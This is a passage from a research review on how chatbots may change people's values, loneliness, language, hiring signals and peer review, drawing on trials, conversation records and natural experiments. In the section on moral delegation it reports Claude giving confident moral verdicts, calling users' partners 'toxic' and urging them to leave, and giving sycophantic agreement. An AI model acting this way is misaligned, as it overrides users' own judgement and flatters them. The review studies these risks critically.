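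That last finding doesn't show that heavy use made people lonelier, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Suppose a man's partner leaves him in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and starts talking to the chatbot for half an hour a night. In the results, he would look like someone the chatbot had made lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the study. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so when average loneliness fell slightly over the month, Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

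A smaller trial did include a group without an AI companion. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with a companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but a trial of this size would probably miss an effect as small as 0.2.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that took AI away from regular users, whereas the studies above all gave people a chatbot. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. About half the participants gave up AI for two weeks and the rest for a single day.

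Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who went without AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. They also saw more people in person, and the difference in time spent socialising grew over time. They worked about as many hours as before. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. When the researchers asked what had changed, 42% described little or no change in their social lives, and 8% mentioned turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI, such as recipes or help with brainstorming.

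These small requests are a social practice, and the experiment suggests that practical use of AI displaces some of them. This displacement may also explain why adding a chatbot often seems to change little. Five minutes of assigned conversation a day leaves a person's habits mostly intact, whereas blocking AI forces a regular user to find another way of doing dozens of small things. But the experiment covered only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depend on it most. Participants also knew what they had given up, and may have made more effort to see friends as a result.

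### Dropout, schedules and self-report

Long studies lose participants, and some of these lost many.

| Study | Length | Began | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | 2,028 | 90% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | 1,364 | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | 1,107 | 90% |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | 2,539 | 39%, after exclusions for missed tasks |
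| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | 625 | 86% of those without AI for two weeks, 74% of the others |

The four-week ChatGPT study describes only the minority who kept talking to a chatbot every day for a month. The experiment that blocked AI had a different problem because more people dropped out of the comparison group, perhaps because they earned about $6 for abstaining while the others earned $80. If the people who left that group were more sociable, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group, and giving up AI would seem more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts and got similar results, but this corrects only for characteristics they recorded.

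Schedules make the conversations artificial. A woman whose brother wants a loan would normally open the chatbot on the night he asks, not at a set time to discuss a topic from a list. Some evidence suggests that assigned chatbots can still stand in for chosen ones. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to converge on their views of their own companion. But these people already knew how to have a relationship with a chatbot, so the result may not apply to someone who has never wanted such a relationship.

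Most of the findings also rest on self-reports, and the few measures of behaviour often don't match them. Two weeks after the AI block ended, people who had gone without AI for longer reported using it less than the comparison group did, but the ChatGPT records that roughly half of participants shared showed no significant difference. People whose chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than others did, but transcript counts suggest that the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster.

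The British trial included a behavioural test of attachment. At the end, participants could stop immediately or give up some of their time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. But they did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold versions, because people with the coldest version often said goodbye too. The questionnaires had shown a clear difference in attachment between versions, so either politeness made the goodbye test less accurate or the questionnaire answers overstated the effect of warmth.

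### Norms among people who know each other

All of these experiments assigned individuals separately, while their friends, relatives and colleagues carried on as before. A man who gives up AI for two weeks and asks his sister for a recipe may be told to ask ChatGPT. If the whole family had given it up, she might have asked him for something the next day. The experiment could therefore have underestimated how much contact would return if everyone stopped using AI together.

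The questions about norms have a similar limitation, because they covered what each participant found acceptable but not what participants thought others would accept. Participants could all become more relaxed about confiding in AI and still hide it from their friends because each expected to be mocked.

An experiment that assigned whole offices instead could question everyone, including people who never opened the chatbot, and ask what their colleagues would think of someone who used one to write a condolence letter. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Colleagues influence each other, so twenty people from one office provide less information than twenty strangers. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 requires roughly 800 unconnected people. If answers from the same office have a correlation of just 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to more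 than 1,500 people in nearly 80 offices. Half of those offices would also have to agree to do without the chatbot for the whole study.

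## Records of conversations with deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots hold records of what people ask when nobody has assigned them a topic. These records are large enough to reveal habits that would rarely appear among a thousand volunteers, such as relying on a chatbot to decide what is right.

### How a company can study chats without reading them

Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, uses language models to summarise users' conversations, because staff don't have time to read a million of them and few users would want them to. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. One model notes the main features of each chat, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar chats, and another model summarises each group. A further model grades every summary for privacy, from 1 if it contains names or other direct identifiers to 5 if it contains only general details. Clio can also drop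 small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Analysts see the summaries and the counts.

These steps make it harder to identify anyone but don't guarantee privacy, because a language model can leave in a detail that identifies someone. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) proposes a tool with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one record hardly changes what the tool publishes. For example, the tool reports only keywords that several conversations share. Such protections also hide rare patterns, so analysts could miss a moral habit that has just begun to spread.

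### Handing over a moral judgement

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model rated these for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

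The researchers call the second risk "value judgement distortion potential". It arises when users rely on the AI to make moral judgements for them or to tell them what their own values are, because the AI's values could then override theirs. The table applies the paper's four levels to the woman whose brother wants a loan.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot helps the user work out her own values | It asks what refusing would mean to her |
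| Mild | She occasionally asks for its moral opinion but keeps the final say | She asks once whether she was wrong to refuse, and it tells her |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it to settle right and wrong, or it gives a very confident verdict on a major decision | She keeps asking whether she is selfish and whether she should feel guilty |
| Severe | She systematically hands over her moral judgement | She also asks it to judge her marriage and her parenting, and tells it she trusts its judgement more than her own |

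According to The Decoder, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in 1 in 1,300. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements in 7,883 conversations, or about 1 in 190.

The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

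In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the moral verdict and seldom argued with it. Most often they wanted a judgement on somebody they knew. Claude called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them.

The scale measures delegation, which may or may not change anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues compare delegation to seeing a doctor, who has power over a patient but may use it as the patient would wish. The scale can also miss changes that involve no delegation. It doesn't count a chatbot that agrees with a user's existing moral judgement, although sycophantic agreement made people in experiments more certain they were right. The neutral chatbots that shifted people's priorities without recommending anything would probably have scored "none".

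### Counting rare conversations

If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 2,100 means about 48,000 severe cases daily. The number of people affected would be smaller, since someone who trusts a chatbot more than herself probably uses it often.

With events this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce a badly wrong count. Suppose a million conversations include 476 severe cases, which is 1 in 2,100. A classifier that catches 90% of them finds 428. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. The total is 1,428, three times the true number, and 70% of the flagged conversations are mistakes.

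Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by screening out most conversations first. But a rate of 1 in 2,100 corresponds to only about 714 conversations in their sample, and the larger model would have produced that many if it had wrongly rated 0.65% of the 110,000 that remained as severe. They checked the model against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. The two agreed exactly in 74% of cases and to within one level in 96%. Fifty conversations are far too few to rule out an error rate below 1%, and a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement to within one level.

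The screening model also produced false negatives. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion. The researchers therefore warn against treating their rates as precise. The difference between topics is more reliable, because classifier errors could produce it only if they were far more common for relationships than for software.

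### A rising trend and high ratings

To study change over a year, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

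The rise began shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. People were also talking more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. The rate can also rise because other kinds of rated conversations become less common. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations involve moral delegation and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 2.9% of the total instead of 2%.

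For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it more often than to the average conversation. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions against their own values. But regret is one of those signs, so we would expect low ratings. The researchers also had no confirmed example of such a value judgement to test their classifier on.

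These ratings could mislead a developer who trained a model on them directly. Companies often use a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people like. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often this happened. The preference model didn't reward the behaviour as strongly as raw ratings might, but it didn't discourage it either.

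### Measuring the diversity of ideas

Records can also show whether users as a group are raising a narrower range of ideas. Qiu and colleagues, whose simulated users converged on one opinion, looked for a similar loss of diversity in WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built this public dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. The version Qiu and colleagues used contains about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year.

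They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "prenatal checkup". They then arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under broader ones. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, the researchers take two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest branch of the tree that contains both. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" might share a small branch on medical ethics, while "abortion" and "import taxes" might meet only near the trunk. The score is

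diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) / log(tree size)

The score is 1 if every pair of concepts meets only at the trunk and 0 if all the concepts are the same. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a branch of 1,000, the ratio is 1,000 and the score is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. The WildChat site switched to a newer version of one of these models on three dates covered by the data, and the trend in diversity turned downwards on each. The paper's summary describes these changes as sudden drops, but the test measures changes in slope. For example, a score that had been falling by 0.01 a month might begin to fall by 0.03 a month. Most outside influences change gradually, so they wouldn't change the slope on exactly those dates.

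Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feedback loop in their model contributed to the changes, since each new version had learned from more recent human writing and preferences. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain of the cause.

### Other reasons for the drops

The mix of users may have changed. People who wanted free access to a new version could have arrived as soon as the site offered it, bringing a narrower set of interests. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot during 2024 and shows that group trends can be misleading. Users as a group moved towards more complex tasks and longer messages, but individuals changed very little. Most of the group's change came from new users who behaved differently from the start.

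To allow for this, Qiu and colleagues checked whether individual users' diversity fell as they went through more version switches. They studied the most active 1% of users and adjusted for the date, language and other differences. Diversity fell on all six versions of the measure, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. The main measure narrowly missed significance.

WildChat also makes it hard to tell users apart, because researchers can link chats only through scrambled internet addresses, and a whole office may share one address. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded the busiest addresses because these probably belonged to shared networks, but the check on individual users relied on the busiest addresses.

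People may also have used the new versions for different things. If a new model writes better essays, more students will ask for essays on the same few set topics, and diversity will fall without anyone's values changing. The formula is very sensitive to such repetition. In a tree of a million concepts, if one concept makes up 3% of all mentions, the score falls to about 0.5 even if everything else is unrelated.

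Some people used WildChat as a free service for their own software, sending thousands of nearly identical requests. Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that began with the same text as many others. Their results were stronger when they included these conversations, so any automated requests they missed may have contributed to the drops.

Even if a new version did cause a drop, it may not have done so by returning users' own ideas to them. New versions can also differ in how often they refuse political questions or how long their answers are, and either could change what people write next. A company could measure the effect of the whole update by giving randomly chosen users the new version a month early. But to isolate the feedback loop, it would need two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on recent users' messages.

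### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose the woman asks Claude whether she is selfish to refuse her brother, and it tells her that she deserves to put herself first. The transcript doesn't show whether she already believed this. She may have decided at dinner and wanted only reassurance, or she may have given up a lifelong belief in family duty.

It also doesn't show what she did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. In some, people had sent messages Claude drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation in which someone had clearly made a value judgement that wasn't their own, but they could detect this only if the user recognised and mentioned it in the same chat. The woman might lend the money after all, or years later regret that she refused, without telling Claude.

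A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If a chatbot told a user to cut off her brother, a friend might have told her the same thing even more firmly. Friends also give confident moral verdicts, but no company has records of them to compare with the chatbot's.

Following the same accounts for months would fill some of these gaps. The Copilot study shows that a provider can do this, although the study tracked what people used the chatbot for rather than what they valued. Software can estimate people's values from their messages, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates are only weak approximations. They call on researchers to collect conversations along with direct measures of how people change. A provider could do this by asking consenting users to fill out a values questionnaire every few months.

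### Who holds the records

AI companies hold nearly all the conversation data and decide what to publish. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) argues that they leave much of their users' detailed behaviour unreported, so researchers began building their own collections.

Outsiders can sometimes get a company to run an analysis for them. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford team chose the questions and wrote the categories, and Anthropic ran Clio and returned statistics and summaries for groups of conversations. The team found that the human led the work in 72% of conversations, but couldn't read any of them to check. It had instead refined its categories on WildChat, using ten conversations for each category. The classifier's accuracy rose from 56% to 100%, but the team measured this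 on the same conversations it had used to correct the classifier.

Researchers can read public collections directly, but these come from unusual groups of people. WildChat's users found it on a site for software developers, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) points out that its set-up may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that people chose to make public, so it probably contains few that embarrassed them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in one release, of which 94,086 are with ChatGPT and only 911 with Claude.

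Researchers can also ask volunteers to donate their chat histories and fill in questionnaires, which would link what people say to a chatbot with what they value. In the experiment that blocked AI for two weeks, roughly half the participants shared their ChatGPT records. People with the most private conversations may be the least willing to share them. Removing names from the records doesn't make them anonymous. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests whether a language model can work out demographic traits from someone's ChatGPT conversations. Donated chats also contain details about people who never agreed to take part, such as the debts of a volunteer's brother.

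## Natural experiments in language, hiring and peer review

Outsiders can't read most chatbot conversations, but they can compare podcasts, news articles, job applications and reviews of scientific papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they didn't arrange the event they are using. It can reveal changes across a whole population, including people who never use a chatbot, but other things may have changed at the same time.

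### Words that spread into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain English words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. These words soon became more common in scientific papers, but perhaps only because scientists pasted in ChatGPT's text. Pasting can't explain why people use these words in unscripted conversation, so *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for them in podcasts.

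To identify the words, the researchers asked three GPT models to polish, improve or clarify scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. "Delve" ranked first, and in one set of abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that an abstract contained it by about 380.

The current version of the study starts from 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes, about a million hours of audio, published between 2017 and April 2026. The researchers kept episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking, and trained a program to remove any that sounded scripted. That left about 825,000 episodes, or 737,000 hours.

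Words become more or less common for many reasons, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. For each favoured word, they found other words whose use had followed almost the same path over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and combined them into a weighted average. They chose words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and left out close synonyms. The average after the release is their estimate of how common the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT. If the estimate is that 50 episodes in 1,000 would have contained "delve" and 72 did, the word is 44% above its expected level.

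| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after the release | "Delve" in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" exceeded its expected level by more than any of the 100 comparison words exceeded theirs. The rise in education podcasts could more easily be due to chance, and the word became slightly less common in sports podcasts.

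The effect extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all too early for ChatGPT to have had any influence.

The program that removed scripted episodes was right only about 90% of the time, so some of the increase may come from hosts reading out AI-written notes. The researchers also ran an experiment that ruled this out. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants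 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

People pick up words from human partners about as much as from chatbots. A chatbot differs mainly in how many people it talks to. The experiment measured an effect that lasted minutes, so the evidence that the words persist for months comes from the podcasts.

### News writing in 34 languages

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for the same pattern in news articles. For each language, Juzek gave a GPT model the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had it complete them. Juzek then compared the model's endings with the journalists' own and listed the twenty nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most.

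These words were on average 15.1% more common in news from 2023 and 2024 than in news from 2020 and 2021. Words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The AI-favoured words rose in 26 of the 34 languages, by 89% in Romanian, 71% in German and 25% in English. They fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese.

The lists of overused words were also similar across languages. In 24 languages, the top 200 included verbs meaning "emphasise", and in 18 they included adjectives meaning "innovative". This may be because a model trained mostly on English carries its English word choices into other languages.

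This evidence is weaker than the podcast study's. The news collection contains shuffled sentences with no record of their outlets, so a change in the mix of outlets could look like a change in language. Juzek makes no strong causal claim. Journalists, unlike podcast guests, can also paste in AI-generated text, so AI may have written some instances of "emphasises" itself rather than influencing journalists to use the word.

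Some of the convergence in writing also began before chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to identify researchers' first languages from their English abstracts. The better model was right for 73% of abstracts from before 2016 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing among the eight options would be right 12.5% of the time. Most of the drop came before ChatGPT, in the years when machine translation became much more fluent. The later drop was small enough to be chance, although with 400 abstracts per period, Utami and Sasano could easily have missed a fall of five points. When they had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, the first language became considerably harder to detect, so heavier use of AI could still speed up the older trend.

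### Whether new wording means new values

An AI assistant can also change what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot, and about half of those relied on it heavily. The proportion of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

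The researchers assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to let the chatbot write, and their essays might have been neutral even without it.

A second analysis avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the students' own revisions with those of three language models. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction. One student had concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added that this would remain true until the cars could be introduced efficiently. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns,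 a category that includes "I" and "my", by 31–56%.

None of this measures what the writers value. People who switched from "cup" to "mug" in the picture game didn't start to care about anything new. "Innovative" is harder to interpret because it is praise. If journalists now write it where they used to write "new", readers will see novelty praised more often, even if no journalist values it more. Better evidence of a change in values would be editors choosing more stories about start-ups and fewer about old family firms, but none of these studies looked for such a change.

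The wording can still affect norms, because people learn what others think partly by reading what others write. Someone who reads fifty neutral essays about money may conclude that most people are undecided, even if half the writers had firm opinions before using a chatbot. Some of those writers may also have become less sure, since writing assistants have shifted their users' opinions in experiments.

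The decline of "delve" may reflect a norm. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once the media had made it a well-known sign of AI writing. OpenAI's models also came to use it less, which could explain the decline without any norm. But the decline began around mid-2024, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which still added "delve" to abstracts far more often than people used it. Less notorious words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", have also stayed common in podcasts. Both facts fit avoidance better than a change in the models. If so, people already valued sounding like themselves, and they avoided only the words they had learned to recognise as signs of AI writing.

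### What a cover letter used to show

In hiring, researchers can observe what people do as well as how they write. A tailored cover letter used to be informative because it took effort. The economist Michael Spence described this principle, called signalling, in 1973. An action can reveal a hidden quality if it is easier for people who have the quality than for those who don't.

Suppose two programmers see an advertisement for a small job. One knows this kind of work and needs two minutes to read the advertisement and write a letter explaining how she would do it. The other would need twenty, because he first has to work out what the employer wants. If such a letter improves the chance of being hired by an amount worth ten minutes' work, only she will write one. The employer can then identify the better programmer even if her letter doesn't mention her skills. Once a program can write these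 letters with one click, both applicants send one, and the employer can't tell from the letters who is better.

Two teams of economists tested this on Freelancer.com, where employers advertise short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023 the company introduced, without announcing it first, a tool that writes a letter to match the advertisement. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. The two studies are *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025).

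| | Cui and colleagues | Galdin and Silbert |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2023 | January 2021 to July 2024 |
| Jobs | 114,000 in web programming and internet marketing | 61,000 in coding, with budgets of $30 to $250 |
| Applications | 5.8 million | 2.7 million |
| How they measured tailoring | Distinctive words shared by the letter and the advertisement | A language model's marks on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the advertisement |
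| Main method | Comparing freelancers with and without the tool, and the market before and after it | Comparing the market before and after ChatGPT, then simulating a market without informative letters |

Cui and colleagues found that freelancers who got access to the tool began to send better tailored letters than those who didn't, and the improvement was largest for those whose earlier letters were the most generic. Using the tool raised the tailoring score by 1.31 standard deviations. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking to use it.

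Before the tool arrived, employers were more likely to start a private chat with freelancers who sent tailored letters. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and getting a chat was 52% weaker, and tailoring no longer predicted who got the job. The change appeared within the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired someone on the site, perhaps because they knew what letters used to look like. Employers now relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which reflect past jobs and reviews. The link between these scores and getting a chat became 22% stronger.

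The link with tailoring also weakened by 36% for letters written without the company's tool. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead. But a freelancer who still wrote every letter herself probably lost out too, because employers couldn't tell that she had.

The 52% figure compares the whole market before and after the tool was introduced, with no second market as a control. GPT-4 came out only a month before the tool and may have contributed. The cause would still be AI writing, but we can't attribute the whole change to this one tool.

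Galdin and Silbert tested whether the letters had worked as Spence described. They measured effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. When the same freelancer spent longer on an application, her letter was usually more specific. Freelancers who spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star review. Employers acted as if they knew this, since a letter one standard deviation better improved the chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less.

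By 2024 the same advantage was worth $15, and better letters no longer predicted five-star work. Among letters written with the company's tool, those that took longer got slightly lower marks. But effort may still show in other ways. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers were more likely to get a job when they spent longer editing the tool's draft, although they may have put more effort into applying for jobs that suited them.

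### Who gets hired

The two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or finished work, or in what freelancers charged. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without informative letters, employers would hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and that wages would fall by 5%.

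Most of the disagreement arises because the teams measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted how many jobs employers filled and at what price, but didn't estimate the ability of the people hired. If an employer hires a weaker programmer instead of a stronger one at the same price, their totals stay the same. The simulation also predicts only a 1.5% fall in the hiring rate, which would be hard to see in a graph of a few months' data.

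The simulation is also more extreme than the real market of 2023. Letters carry no information in the simulation, but they still carried some in the real market, where freelancers had used the company's tool for only 17% of applications. We would therefore expect the real effects to be smaller, which probably explains why Cui and colleagues didn't see the 5% fall in wages.

The remaining disagreement is about reputation. Cui and colleagues think matching may have held up because employers could turn to work histories. Employers in the simulation can also see reputation, but it helps them little, because everything visible about a freelancer apart from the letter and the price explains only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers who can't judge ability give more weight to price, and the more able freelancers tend to charge more.

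That 3% depends on the model, however. Galdin and Silbert inferred the freelancers' ability from the prices they asked and the effort they put into their letters, rather than testing it, and assumed that signalling worked as in Spence's theory. The simulated employers also can't invent a replacement for the letters, such as a short paid trial. In the researchers' data, the hiring rate was 3% lower after ChatGPT's release than before, and the average winning price fell from $113 to $108. This is close to the prediction, but much else changed between 2021 and 2024, including the number of applicants per job, which doubled.

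The evidence best supports the conclusion that cover letters lost much of their value to employers while the market kept filling jobs. Weaker freelancers may plausibly get more of those jobs now, but this has not yet been shown. A direct test would compare the quality of finished work before and after this change, preferably with judges who don't know when it was done. The loss could be greater elsewhere, for example among school-leavers applying for a first job, who have no reviews for an employer to fall back on.

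### Peer review

Scientists decide what to publish partly through peer review, in which other researchers comment on a paper and score it. Reviewing also takes effort, and authors and editors assume that a reviewer has read the paper and formed a judgement.

Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. A detection program had classified 21% of its 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. To compare reviews of the same work, the researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had received one review classified as AI-generated and one that was not. They then used a language model to list the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned.

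Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention whether a method would work at larger scale. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The study's abstract puts the gap at a full point, which doesn't match these averages. An earlier comparison, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), found that AI-assisted reviews at the same conference in 2024 and 2025 gave middling scores more often. More middling scores would raise the average if most human scores are low.

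Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier or less expert, so they might have overlooked a muddled argument even without it. The detection program also makes some mistakes.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem of choice through a randomised experiment at another AI conference, ICML 2026. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models and others to a rule that allowed limited help. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5–7% longer, but the rule made almost no difference to scores, reviewers' confidence or which papers were accepted.

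But the experiment compared two rules about AI use, and many reviewers broke the rule they were given. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted a use that it didn't allow. If using AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, and 60% of reviewers used it under the permissive rule and 22.5% under the ban, the average scores would differ by only about 0.11 points. The experiment is good evidence that a ban of this kind changes little, but weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody used AI, or if everybody did.

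It also measured scores and decisions, whereas the clearest difference at ICLR was in the reasons reviewers gave. Two reviewers can give a paper the same mark for different reasons, and authors respond to the reasons. Authors will spend less time on clarity if reviewers stop criticizing unclear writing. They will also supply code and data if reviewers keep asking for them, which many scientists would welcome. The standard for a good paper could shift in this way without affecting this year's decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models' reviews of 300 ICLR papers with human reviews. It supports using the models for extra criticism but warns against treating their scores and priorities as interchangeable with those of human reviewers.

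### Why a questionnaire on values would miss this

If Freelancer.com's employers had answered a values questionnaire in 2022 and again in 2024, they would probably have said both times that they wanted capable people who took an interest in the job. Freelancers would probably have said both times that they wanted a fair chance to show what they could do. Their habits would look much the same too, since employers still received cover letters. But although the letters were more polished, employers could learn less from them.

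People kept writing letters after the practice had lost much of its purpose, so a survey of how often they wrote them would have shown no problem. By contrast, when the Thursday meetings stopped because one friend took her troubles to a chatbot, anyone could see that the practice had ended.

The economists found the change by checking whether better letters still went with better work. Researchers could test in a similar way whether other practices still serve their purpose. A university could check each year whether application essays still predict how well students do. A conference could ask reviewers to rank the qualities that matter in a paper and compare the ranking with what their reviews discuss. If reviewers put clarity first but rarely mention it in their reviews, the reviews no longer express their values, even though the values are intact.

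The check is harder to make in private life, where nobody records the outcome. If any letter of condolence might come from a chatbot, a friend who spends an evening writing one by hand may get no extra credit for it, like the freelancer who still writes her own applications. She might phone or bring dinner instead, much as employers turned to reputation. Or she might just stop writing, and a researcher who asked how much she valued friendship would miss the change because her answer would be the same as before.

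## Surveys of values, norms and reliance on AI

Nobody keeps public records of whom people confide in, so researchers have to ask people directly. Surveys can also include people who never use a chatbot. But in most surveys on AI, each person has answered only once, so the results describe habits and opinions at one moment.

### How many people confide in AI

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% at least occasionally sought personal and emotional support from them, such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. A quarter had "deep and meaningful conversations" with them, for example about religion and morality.

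Regular users made up 68% of the sample, so the 31% of them who sought support are about 21% of everyone surveyed. Some figures from other surveys around the same time are much higher. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 and found that 59% of UK participants had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 49% in Spain and about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands. *One in three use AI for emotional support* (Techworld BD, 2025) reports a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults by the government's AI Security Institute.

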